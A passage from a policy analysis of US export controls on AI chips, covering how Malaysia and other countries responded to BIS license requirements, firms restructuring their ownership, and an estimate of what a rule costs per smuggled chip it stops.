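Malaysia was already tightening its own controls before BIS added it to the list of countries that need licenses. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or transship American AI chips. Its plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use may also help Malaysian buyers get licenses, because BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews applications.

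The responses of the other four governments are harder to judge so soon after the rule took effect. Singapore already prosecutes buyers who lie to suppliers, and Indonesian police have helped the FBI look for Megaspeed's chips, yet BIS put both countries under the same license requirement as Thailand and Brazil. Their governments could reasonably question whether cooperating is worthwhile. If they decide it isn't, American investigators will lose the help of the local police and customs officers they depend on.

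A commentary from Fudan University in China argues that data centers on foreign soil could become something like American "enclaves" if Washington sent officials to examine their servers and operating logs. The argument suits Beijing, but governments that want control over their own computing power could easily agree with it. They might find it easier to accept having their own officials count the chips and share the results with BIS.

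### Chinese chips and rearranged ownership

Buyers who resent American rules could in principle turn to Chinese chips, but this has been hard. In the best-known attempt, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project in May 2025 that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement within days. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules. The following month, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most would stay in China. Huawei's output may have grown since then, so this is weak evidence about 2027.

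Nexperia's Chinese business found replacements much faster. It began looking for other suppliers of transistor wafers in late 2025, and its Dongguan plant was operating again by September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the business has been approving Chinese wafer suppliers. Transistors are far easier to replace than AI processors, but a company that has switched suppliers may not switch back when the rules change.

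Companies also respond by changing their ownership. After BIS listed Wingtech, the company agreed to sell its electronics assembly business to Luxshare, another Chinese manufacturer. The sale helped the business avoid the consequences of Wingtech's listing, but the headquarters and parent test would still cover it because its new owner is Chinese. GDS cut its stake in DayOne below 20 percent, and G42 has reportedly considered selling a majority of its shares to Americans. These deals had other motives too, including the need for capital, so it is hard to say how much investment the rules have redirected or whether any of the changes made diversion less likely.

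### What diversion costs

The costs of ownership rules have to be weighed against the harm from doing nothing. Smugglers brought roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. Nobody can put a convincing dollar value on the harm from the military and espionage uses that BIS fears, but it is possible to calculate a rule's cost per chip stopped.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year, about what Honda lost in 2025. If it cut smuggling by a tenth from the 2025 level, it would keep out 48,000 H100-equivalents at about $21,000 each, slightly less than the price of a new H100. Many officials would consider that worthwhile. If it cut smuggling by only 1 percent, each H100-equivalent kept out would cost about $208,000, and the money would be better spent on inspections. For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule is probably closer to the second case, because the headquarters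 and parent test already covers most of the same buyers.

Diversion also harms honest buyers. Hospitals and banks in Malaysia and the four other countries now wait for licenses because other people smuggled chips. If BIS had been able to find the smugglers sooner, it would have had less reason to restrict everyone else. Kit Conklin of Exiger, which sells supply chain screening, told Axios that the Affiliates Rule gives companies clarity. His employer benefits from such rules, but an exporter may well prefer a clear ownership threshold to a license requirement for an entire country.
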